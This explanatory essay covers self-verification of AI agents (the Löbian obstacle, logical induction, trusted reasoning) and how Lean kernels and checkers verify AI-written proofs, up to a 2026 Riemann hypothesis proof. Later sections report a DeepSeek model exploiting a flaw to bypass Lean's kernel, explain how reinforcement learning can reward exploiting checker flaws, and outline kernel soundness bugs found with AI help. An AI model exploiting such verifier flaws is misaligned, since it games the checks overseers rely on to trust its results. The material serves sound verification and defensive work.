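*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to AI systems that build or become other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve building further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design runs into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

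Suppose an agent runs a company's servers. It uses a theory T that describes them, and it performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It now considers handing its job to a faster successor with the same theory and rule.

1. The handover is safe if everything the successor does is safe.
2. The agent can read the successor's code, so T proves that if the successor performs an action b, then □Safe(b).
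3. The agent needs Safe(b), so it needs T to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves Safe(b).

Step 3 has to work for every action the successor might perform, including bad ones. The agent cannot have examined them all, because then it would not need a faster successor. Let c be the action "delete all backups", and suppose that T proves c unsafe. If T also proved □Safe(c) → Safe(c), it would prove ¬□Safe(c), which says that T has no proof of Safe(c). An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so T would have proved its own consistency.

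The agent can still approve a successor whose code rules out harmful actions in some other way, for instance by allowing it only to restart machines. But the agent can't use the argument that looks most natural, that the successor will only take actions it has proved safe. The same limit applies to the agent's future self if the agent needs a proof before leaving itself switched on until tomorrow.

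Having limited computing power does not, in general, let a reasoner avoid this problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded memory and speed.

The agent has an easy way around this problem if it stays involved. For any particular number n, T proves "if n encodes a derivation of A, then A". If n encodes such a derivation, T can use it to prove A, and if not, T can prove by calculation that it doesn't. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing this. So the successor can submit each derivation for the agent to check before the successor acts. This is the loop of proposer and checker again, so the agent never hands over completely.

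### Stronger theories

A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent even though T cannot. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each T(n+1) be Tn with the axiom Con(Tn) added. Suppose "safe" means that a program never does some forbidden thing, which is a Π1 statement. If T0 is consistent, every Π1 statement it proves is true, and T1 can prove this implication. Since T1 also has Con(T0) as an axiom, an agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0.

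An agent that starts with T3 can therefore have a line of three successors, using T2, T1 and T0, and the last of them can't approve another like itself. Combining all the theories does not help, because Gödel's theorem also applies to their union, even though the union contains Con(Tn) for every n.

Proof assistants meet the same limit when people use them to check themselves. John Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) concerns a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), whose kernel is about 400 lines of code in the programming language OCaml. Harrison could not hope to prove in HOL that HOL is consistent, so he proved two neighbouring statements:

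- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The axiom of infinity is the assumption that there is an infinite type of individuals. Without it, a single individual is enough, every type built from it is finite, and all the types fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL has. Once the axiom of infinity is included, the types grow without limit, from the whole numbers to sets of whole numbers, to sets of those sets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all, so the extra axiom supplies one. Ordinary set theory has such a set, which the standard model of Isabelle/HOL also required, so the extra axiom is not controversial.

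Someone who doubts HOL's consistency has no reason to trust HOL with an additional axiom, but Harrison was mostly worried about bugs in the program. Almost all the implementation bugs found in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. In HOL, two variables can share the name x if they have different types. For example, a function can accept an x of type `bool` and return a fixed x of type α. If a user replaces α with `bool` and the program does not rename either variable, the two become one, and the constant function now returns its input. The kernel has a complicated procedure to prevent this, and Harrison proved that a detailed model of it works.

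A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced the proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would appear in that proof, and noted that Isabelle/HOL, which has quite different internals, could recheck it. More seriously, the model of HOL Light used in the proof left out the rules for definitions and treated the OCaml code somewhat loosely. Harrison knew of one real weakness the model missed, which was that OCaml's strings could be altered after their creation, leaving the kernel's data imperfectly protected. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later added the rules for definitions and a verified implementation.

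Consistency alone does not give an agent □A → A for every kind of statement A. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to prove that principle directly. Working in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, they assumed that a large cardinal exists and used it to build a model of HOL inside HOL. If HOL proves A, then A is true in the model. This doesn't yet establish A, because the words in A might mean something else in the model, as "whole number" does in some models of set theory. Their program therefore also proves that the particular A means the same thing inside the model as outside it, and A follows.

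*New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, explains that Kumar had earlier obtained a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and that the new paper derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. The large cardinal is still an assumption that HOL cannot prove. A parent that uses it can trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, so each handover again loses some logical strength. Fallenstein and Kumar also extended the method to an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, with self-replacing systems in mind.

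Later work on tiling suggests that an agent must pass on more to its successors than trust in proofs. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property does not generally tile in isolation. An argument that successors will keep the property relies on other facts about the agent, which the successors must also keep.

### Weaker theories

Starting in 1993, the logician and computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories weak enough to escape Gödel's theorem. His self-verifying systems contain an axiom stating, in effect, that no derivation from the system's axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent, because the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency. Willard proved that certain weaker systems remain consistent with the axiom included.

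Some theories of arithmetic can prove their own consistency because they do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product. They can express "z is the product of x and y", but they can't prove that such a z always exists. Doubling a number n times makes it only n binary digits longer, whereas squaring it n times makes it about 2ⁿ times as long. Without the faster growth that repeated squaring gives, a theory cannot carry out the reasoning about encoded derivations that Gödel's argument requires. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that two of his exceptions to Gödel's result no longer hold if multiplication is assumed to be total.

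The consistency that those two systems certify is also limited to semantic tableaux, a style of derivation without lemmas. Removing lemmas from a derivation can make its size grow like a tower of exponentials, and a system that can't prove that products exist can't prove that these larger derivations exist. So it can't use the consistency of lemma-free derivations to prove that derivations with lemmas are consistent too.

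This is a serious loss for the server agent, because its theory could no longer prove that, for all x and y, a table with x rows and y columns has some number of cells. The certificate is an axiom, so all the reassurance comes from Willard's proof that the axiom is harmless, which uses stronger mathematics.

### Probability in place of proof

An agent might settle for being confident, rather than certain, that its later conclusions are right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a theorem prover lists more theorems. Such a program is called a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

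The self-trust theorem concerns a sequence of statements A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which an efficient program can write down. On day n, the inductor considers the probability it will give to Aₙ on some later day, and a threshold p such as 0.95. Let w be 0 if the later probability is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ for a small positive δ, and in proportion between the two. The theorem states that

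expected value of (Aₙ × w) ≳ p × expected value of w,

where Aₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, the inductor computes both expectations on day n, and ≳ means that any shortfall tends to zero as n grows. Roughly, if we ask the inductor how likely Aₙ is, given that it will later consider Aₙ more than 95% likely, it answers with at least 95%. This holds even if it thinks Aₙ improbable today.

The weight w is gradual because of self-referential sentences like the one behind Gödel's theorem. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on the later day, the inductor gives Aₙ a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, Aₙ is false, so an inductor that learns this exact value should give Aₙ a very low probability. If it learns only that the later value is extremely close to 0.5, it gives Aₙ a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017),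 an account of the same work for philosophers, describes this as limited-precision access to future beliefs.

This result does avoid the obstacle in Löb's theorem, but it is much weaker than □A → A. It holds only in the long run, so the inductor may trust itself wrongly on any finite number of days. The inequality is also almost vacuous when w is expected to be close to zero. An agent that acts on 95% confidence must also expect to be wrong sometimes, even when its trust in itself is justified. An inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic (PA) becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any computable length limit, however fast the limit grows with n. Its probability for Con(PA), which has no length limit, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

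### Consistency as an infinite list

The logician Sergei Artemov denies that Gödel's theorem rules out self-certification. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he reads Hilbert as treating consistency as an infinite series of statements, each saying that a particular derivation contains no contradiction. A consistency proof is then a method that takes any derivation and produces a proof that it contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the method always works. Artemov calls this a selector proof, and he found one for Peano arithmetic (PA) that PA can formalize.

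Given a derivation d, the method works as follows.

1. Compute a bound n on the complexity of the formulas in d.
2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA can define truth for each fixed n, although by a theorem of Alfred Tarski it can't define truth for all its formulas at once.
3. Prove in PA that the axioms in d are true in this sense and that the rules preserve truth.
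4. 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so d does not end in it.

PA proves that this method succeeds for every d. That is, it proves "for every x, PA proves that x does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1". But by Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove "for every x, x does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1".

Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the second statement, Con(PA), is too strong to express consistency. Some models of PA, like the strange model of set theory, contain an extra "number" that counts as the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. No real derivation has such a code, so on Artemov's view the extra numbers should not matter.

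The trouble with this argument is that it applies to every statement that begins "for every number". One contributor to the 2019 mailing-list thread *Forward* compared Con(PA) with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The usual formalization of Goldbach's conjecture also ranges over the extra numbers in nonstandard models, and nobody thinks it misstates the conjecture. In the same thread, the mathematician Timothy Chow replied that Gödel's theorem is about real derivations and means that there is no finite derivation of Con(PA) in PA. He thought that accepting an infinite scheme as a proof of consistency was tenable but not new.

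Heck objected that provability of each instance is too easy to achieve. A weak theory proves "for every n, T proves that n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1" even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom, because such a T proves everything. Grobner describes a selector that exploits this by checking whether n encodes a contradiction and, if it does, using the contradiction to prove that it doesn't. Artemov answered Heck that he had proposed a different notion. He requires an ordinary mathematical proof of consistency first, and lets PA formalize only that proof, which excludes such tricks.

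Gadsby shows that a theory T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this condition is trivial, since it says only that if T is consistent, then T is consistent. If W is T with Con(T) added, no selector proof exists unless T is inconsistent.

Both sides agree about which derivations exist, and much of the dispute is about which statement should be called "consistency". For an AI system, this choice matters little. Artemov writes that his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI, but getting from "PA proves that d is harmless, for every d" to "every d is harmless" requires the principle that what PA proves is true, which is the premise the server agent lacked. The selector gives the agent a separate proof for each derivation the selector is shown, but the agent could already check those derivations one at a time.

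### Can an accurate, trusted system reason as well as people?

When users vouch for a system that cannot certify its own consistency, they may seem to know something it cannot. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. Given how the paper defines these terms, the theorem does not imply that safe and trustworthy AI will always reason less well than people do.

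- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain.
- A group of people **trust** it if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- It has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, system A judges whether programs always stop, and it always either gives a verdict or abstains. The proof uses a program that runs A on its own code. If A's verdict is "it always stops", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A cannot give that verdict, because it would be false. So anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that the program stops, while A has to abstain.

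Trust is not really needed here, because anyone can run the program and watch it stop. Trust matters in the full version, where a new program takes as input any program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record ends with A approving P, the new program runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. The new program stops on every input as long as A never approves a program that can run forever. Test runs, however many, could not establish that it always stops, but a short proof can, assuming A is accurate. A cannot approve the new program, because given a record of that approval, the program would have to return something different from its own output.

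Accuracy is very different from safety. A system that always abstains is accurate, and a correct answer can do harm. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that accuracy is close to safety in some situations.

Calling A "trusted" lets the humans assume that A is accurate, a premise that A does not have. Without it, they can prove only that if A is accurate, the program always stops, and an AI system could prove that too. The definition of human-level reasoning does not restrict where the premises of a "provably correct" solution come from, so it counts the humans' assumption as part of their ability.

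The "human-level" standard is also so strict that a single failure disqualifies a reasoner, and people fail it too. Suppose a program asks Maria whether it will stop, then does the opposite of what she says. If Maria never answers wrongly, she has to decline to answer, but her colleagues, who trust her, know that the program stops.

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate some of this. They present the result as a worst-case limit, accept that looser definitions may be compatible, and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They also show that the limit does not depend on infinite searches. For any N, there is a program that does not stop within N steps. A needs almost N steps to establish this, but someone who trusts A has a short proof whose length does not grow with N.

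The theorem therefore distinguishes A from anyone else, human or machine, who assumes that A is accurate. A second AI system, B, can make this assumption and answer the question that A must leave open. Someone can then write a program that consults B.

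## How a proof assistant checks what an AI writes

The server agent could check each derivation a successor submitted, though it could not approve the successor in advance. Proof assistants work the same way, whoever the author is. A language model can write any text, but a small program called the kernel determines whether that text yields a theorem. Other parts of the proof assistant first build a longer, more explicit object from the text, and the kernel checks that object instead of the text itself.

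### From source text to a checked term

The lemma in the ten-line derivation earlier was that "A and B" implies "B and A". A model could prove it in Lean like this:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

A program called the elaborator first turns the statement into a term, an expression in Lean's logic with nothing left implicit. Lean then runs the tactics that follow the word `by`. These are programs that build a proof by replacing a placeholder with terms, which may contain further placeholders, until none remain.

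| Source text | Still to prove | Proof so far |
|---|---|---|
| `by` | A ∧ B → B ∧ A | `?1` |
| `intro h` | B ∧ A, given h : A ∧ B | `fun h => ?2` |
| `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | nothing | `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` |

The elaborator also has to supply what the last line leaves out. Angle brackets can build many kinds of pair in Lean, but the goal here is B ∧ A, so the elaborator chooses `And.intro`, the introduction rule for "and". It expands `h.2` and `h.1` into the two elimination rules. With every argument written out, the result is:

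`fun A B h => @And.intro B A (@And.right A B h) (@And.left A B h)`

The kernel receives this term and the elaborated statement, and tests them as follows.

1. The statement must be a well-formed proposition that uses only constants Lean already has, and no placeholders may remain.
2. `And.right` turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of b. Its input `h` has type A ∧ B, which fits, so this part of the term proves B.
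3. In the same way, the part with `And.left` proves A.
4. `And.intro B A` needs a proof of B and then a proof of A. It gets them in that order, so it proves B ∧ A.
5. The whole term is therefore a function that takes propositions A and B and a proof of A ∧ B, and returns a proof of B ∧ A. The kernel compares this type with the statement, finds that they agree, and stores the theorem under the name `swap`.

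In most of these steps, the kernel compares two types. In this proof the types match symbol for symbol, but often they match only after some computation, and then the kernel must test whether they are definitionally equal. Terms can also be far longer than the text that produced them, because one word in the source may call a tactic that searches for a proof and writes out hundreds of steps.

### Mistakes before the kernel

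Suppose the model had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`. The elaborator would normally report an error, but suppose it has a bug and passes the term on. At step 4 the kernel finds a proof of A where `And.intro B A` needs a proof of B. No computation makes the variables A and B equal, so the kernel rejects the term.

If the model, a tactic or the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel may receive a different term, but a correct kernel still accepts only valid proofs. It either rejects the term or accepts it as a proof of some statement, which may not be the one the user wanted. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a firm's accounts add up without knowing the business.

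Proof assistants allow people to accept proofs from contributors they know nothing about. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. In earlier online mathematics collaborations, human moderators reviewed the contributions, but this project had too many questions for that. It instead required every contribution to be written in Lean, whether it came from a person or an automated prover, so nobody had to judge how reliable the source was. Most of the work was routine for machines, but proving that one implication fails took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

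### Two ways to keep a kernel in charge

Proof assistants use two designs, both about fifty years old, to keep unproved statements from being accepted as theorems. Robin Milner developed one of them for Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant announced in 1975. He also designed a programming language for it, ML, whose type system enforces this protection. According to Paulson's history *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), theorems in Edinburgh LCF are data of a special type, `thm`, which only the functions in the kernel can create. Each of these functions applies one rule of the logic. For example, one function might take the theorems A and B and return the theorem A ∧ B. Users can write tactics of any length in ML, but the ML compiler rejects any tactic that would create a `thm` in another way.

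If a `thm` exists, the kernel must have built it by correct steps, so the system does not need to keep the proof. The Edinburgh LCF manual presents this as a practical gain, since large proofs had tended to fill the computer's memory. HOL Light and Isabelle descend from this design.

The other design goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the AUTOMATH project in the late 1960s. His system wrote each proof out in full as an object that a simple program could check. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces such objects and the program that checks them is small enough to write and inspect independently.

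An LCF-style system stores no proof for a sceptic to examine, so repeating the check means running all the tactics again, including any slow searches. The sceptic also has to trust the ML compiler to protect the type `thm`, and Harrison's concern about OCaml's mutable strings was an example of this risk. With stored proofs, the sceptic can ignore the tactics and the language they ran in, but has to store and read the proofs, which can be enormous.

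Lean stores its proofs as terms, and people have written several checkers for them. According to the MadMode blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core of one checker written in Rust has over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. HOL Light's whole kernel has about 400. Still, one determined person could write 5,000 lines. In an October 2026 interview with Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura recalled that OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. He said community members rechecked it with checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

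### How much belongs in the kernel

Lean's kernel is larger than HOL Light's mainly because it handles more kinds of definition and more computation. In July 2026 a flaw in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. In response, Paulson, one of Isabelle's main developers, objected to the kernel's size in a Machine Logic post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

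When a user of Isabelle/HOL, a system in the LCF tradition, defines a type of lists or trees, a large program outside the kernel constructs it from simpler types and proves its properties, such as the principle of induction, through the kernel's ordinary rules. If that program has a bug, the construction fails, but no false theorem results. In Lean, the kernel itself checks whether an inductive definition is acceptable and generates its rules of induction and computation, so `False` may become provable if the kernel accepts a bad definition.

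Type theorists want the extra machinery mainly for computation. If a proof needs a calculation with a billion steps, a kernel that only applies logical rules needs an inference for each step, whereas one that can run programs needs only a short term that makes it run the calculation. Georges Gonthier used this in his Coq proof that four colours are enough for any map (the four colour theorem). He proved that a program for testing map configurations was correct, then had the kernel run it on the hundreds of configurations the theorem depends on.

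Computation in the kernel also makes dependent types, which can mention numbers and other data, much easier to use. If the kernel can compute 2 + 2, it can treat a list of length 2 + 2 as a list of length 4 without a separate proof. Types in higher-order logic can't contain numbers in this way, so leaving arithmetic outside the kernel causes fewer difficulties in Isabelle/HOL.

Lean's history gives some support to the case for a small kernel. Its designers wanted a leaner kernel than Coq's, partly because people regularly reported soundness bugs in Coq, caused by interactions among many features. Carneiro reports that nobody ever found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 3 translated nested inductive types into simpler ones outside the kernel. Lean 4 moved the handling of these types into the kernel, and also added fast arithmetic on large numbers and built-in access to the fields of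 records. These changes introduced some soundness bugs. The comparison isn't quite fair to Lean 4, because far more people now examine it, and so do AI systems that are good at finding flaws.

### Checking an author nobody trusts

Even with a perfect kernel, a Lean file can mislead its readers. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes "+" on whole numbers mean multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel is right to accept this, since 1 × 0 is 0. But Lean's usual commands for displaying the theorem still print it as 1 + 0 = 0, and lean4checker, the standard rechecking tool at the time, found nothing wrong.

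*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the Italian company noze, lists several further gaps. An author can declare an extra axiom and so assume what needed proving. A lemma can contain `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, though with a warning. The tactic `native_decide` leaves a calculation to Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. The command `#print axioms` is meant to show what a theorem assumes, but it runs inside the same program as the author's code. Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion of Rute's proposal that a Lean file can run arbitrary code when somebody opens it. That code could alter the command's output, or even the copy of Lean on the computer.

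Rute's proposal came shortly after a DeepSeek model exploited a flaw that let theorems bypass the kernel. Rute wanted an official tool that would check an exported proof with a trusted kernel, list the axioms it depends on, and compare its statement with a reference statement from someone other than the author. Two volunteers had already built prototypes. One of them, who writes as GasStationManager, explained that AI made this urgent because reinforcement learning rewards a model for each theorem the checker accepts, so if the model happens to find a flaw in the checker, further training reinforces exploiting it.

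The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, now has a tool of this kind called Comparator. The user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a reference file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The author supplies the solution. Comparator then works roughly as follows.

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what any hostile code in them can reach, and exports the results as inert files. An inert file contains only data for a checker to read, so there is no code in it to run.
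2. It checks that the theorem is the same term in both exports, and that the definitions behind that term are the same as well.
3. It checks that the proof depends only on the permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel.

The redefined "+" fails at step 2, because the two terms contain different additions though they look alike on screen. `sorry` and `native_decide` fail at step 3, because Lean records each use of them as an axiom. The author can then add any definitions, lemmas and tactics that help with the proof. Comparator can't supply a correct reference statement, so whoever writes that file has to get the statement right.

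Full checks of this kind take time. Chris Bailey, who wrote the Rust checker nanoda, thought they suited high-profile results but not the training of a model, where a program may have to check millions of attempts. A model may therefore be trained with a faster, weaker check than the one used for a published theorem.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Carneiro names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as three ways to guard against errors in a kernel. Testing is the weakest against soundness bugs, because they are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought to test.

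Reimplementation works better because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake in different languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But shared mistakes are still possible, because checkers for the same logic handle the same difficult cases and their programmers read the same descriptions of it. In July 2026, both nanoda and Lean's own kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

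A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only correct derivations. Every such proof relies on assumptions, which vary considerably from proof to proof. Gödel's theorem partly explains why assumptions are needed, because a proof that a checker never accepts `False` is also a proof that the logic it checks is consistent.

MetaRocq's checker covers most of Rocq's logic and needs the assumption, mentioned earlier, that Rocq's expressions normalize. The checker compares expressions by reducing them, and Rocq accepts only programs that provably stop, so the developers need the assumption to show that the reduction ends. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent Rocq can't prove the assumption, so they take it as an axiom. If the axiom failed for some expression, the most direct effect would be that the checker runs forever on it, which is less harmful than accepting a bad proof.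 But the formal theorem about the checker would no longer guarantee anything.

Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers proved in HOL4, a related system, that every theorem Candle produces is true in the standard set-theoretic interpretation of higher-order logic. Like Harrison's proof, theirs assumes a set theory strong enough to contain that interpretation. It comes much closer than Harrison's to covering the program that actually runs, because Candle uses CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. According to *50 years of proof assistants*, CakeML's developers wrote a tiny compiler in pure logic, proved it correct, used its language to build a larger one, and ended with a compiler in both source code and machine instructions and a proof that the two agree. Candle's guarantee therefore extends to the machine code, but it still assumes that the processor and operating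 system behave as the developers' model describes.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean, is written in Lean and runs 20 to 50% slower than the official C++ kernel. Carneiro could not use MetaRocq's axiom because it is false for Lean. He aims to prove that each function in the checker respects the typing rules of Lean's logic, which would not by itself show that the logic is consistent. The work has already exposed a soundness bug. In January 2025, Broekhoff listed a soundness proof for the kernel and a machine-checked consistency proof for the logic as unfinished stages of Lean's verification. Even a finished proof would cover only Lean4Lean's source code. Lean's compiler, which turns that code into a running program, has not been proved correct.

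Two newer checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, have proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, describe these proofs as "relative to set theory". This probably means a set theory stronger than ZFC, since ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that Lean's full logic is consistent. Either the proofs assume large cardinals or something equally strong, or they cover only part of Lean's logic. They address the implementation and the logic together, so someone who accepts the set theory doesn't need a separate theorem that Lean's rules are consistent.

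### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

All of this machinery was used on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero, and it implies precise estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and a library of Lean code. The library has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe the proof.

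A week earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in English.

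The statement came from Mathlib. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated proposition and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib's definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, existed before the proof and is one line long. It states that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but functions in Lean must return a value for every input. The definition of the zeta function comes from Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They also used their theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a badly wrong definition.

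To compare the two statements, the community wrote a small file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. They then ran two tools, Comparator and `con-leche --compare`, and both matched Alpöge's theorem exactly to Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. The library has five main theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both tools matched all five to their intended statements.

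Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export exactly. Matching exports show that everyone was checking the same proof, but not that the proof is valid.

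Checkers could then work on that file without running any of Alpöge's code. The results differ in scope because some programs checked the entire export and others checked the library's 175,187 modules separately.

| Checker | Accepted by 22 November | Proof that the checker is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | every module | none |
| Lean4Lean | every module | incomplete |
| nanoda | the full export | none |
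| con-leche | the full export | yes, relative to set theory |
| con-ron | the export | yes, relative to set theory |

The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but according to Sutherland's log, the kernel was still running through the full export a day later. This discrepancy matters little because the kernel had already accepted every module. The programs varied widely in speed, and nanoda needed only 28 minutes on 80 threads, according to Xataka.

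unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports from the log that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms: propositional extensionality (`propext`), a form of the axiom of choice (`Classical.choice`), and `Quot.sound`, which makes related elements equal when a user groups them into classes. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a far smaller case, also uses only these axioms. Claude Fable 5 wrote the first version of about 3,600 lines of Lean, and the researchers then compared its definitions and theorems by hand with those in their paper.

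Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. But two checkers accepted the same false proof in July, so agreement between ordinary checkers would be somewhat weaker evidence than that suggests. Acceptance by con-leche and con-ron is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on different programmers having made different mistakes. Either of those two could accept a false proof only if the set theory were wrong, or if there were a fault in the checking of the correctness proof or in the computer that ran the checker.

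The checks did not require anyone to understand the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that it was exceedingly likely to be correct but that no human yet understood it.

A sceptic about large infinite sets can also accept this theorem without accepting that Lean's axioms are true. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. It says that for every n from 1 upwards, the sum of the divisors of n is at most H + e^H·ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A finite calculation can check each n, so this is a Π1 statement, and if Lean's logic is consistent, any Π1 statement it proves is true. Lagarias's argument uses ordinary mathematics that Lean's logic can reproduce, so a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also gives a proof of the inequality. Anyone who accepts that Lean's logic is consistent and that the checkers worked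 correctly therefore has reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, even if they doubt that inaccessible cardinals exist.

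## False proofs that AI systems found in proof checkers

Anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of a Lean proof has to trust that the checkers worked correctly. In the months before that proof appeared, people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of `False`, and one person used such a flaw to "disprove" a famous conjecture.

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in Rocq, in Lean's official kernel and in two other checkers for Lean, nanoda and Lean4Lean. Stérin cautioned that the model had more expert hints for some systems than for others, so the experiment doesn't show which systems are more reliable.

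### July: a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July the Lean developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug. Lean's release notes (2026) credit the discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug involved free variables. A variable in a proof normally stands for something the proof has introduced, such as a temporary assumption, but a free variable does not, so a term that contains one can rely on an assumption that the proof never discharges. The kernel rejected free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions but failed to check for them in "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later computation. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors,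 was not vulnerable.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified checker Candle, published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

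The flaw was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. For example, a tree can be a node together with a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" uses itself inside the type "list". To handle this, the kernel generates a special list type just for trees. If a container type like "list" also takes a label that none of its contents mention, the label drops out of the generated type. The kernel checked only the generated type, so it never checked the label. An ill-typed expression in that position was enough to prove `False`.

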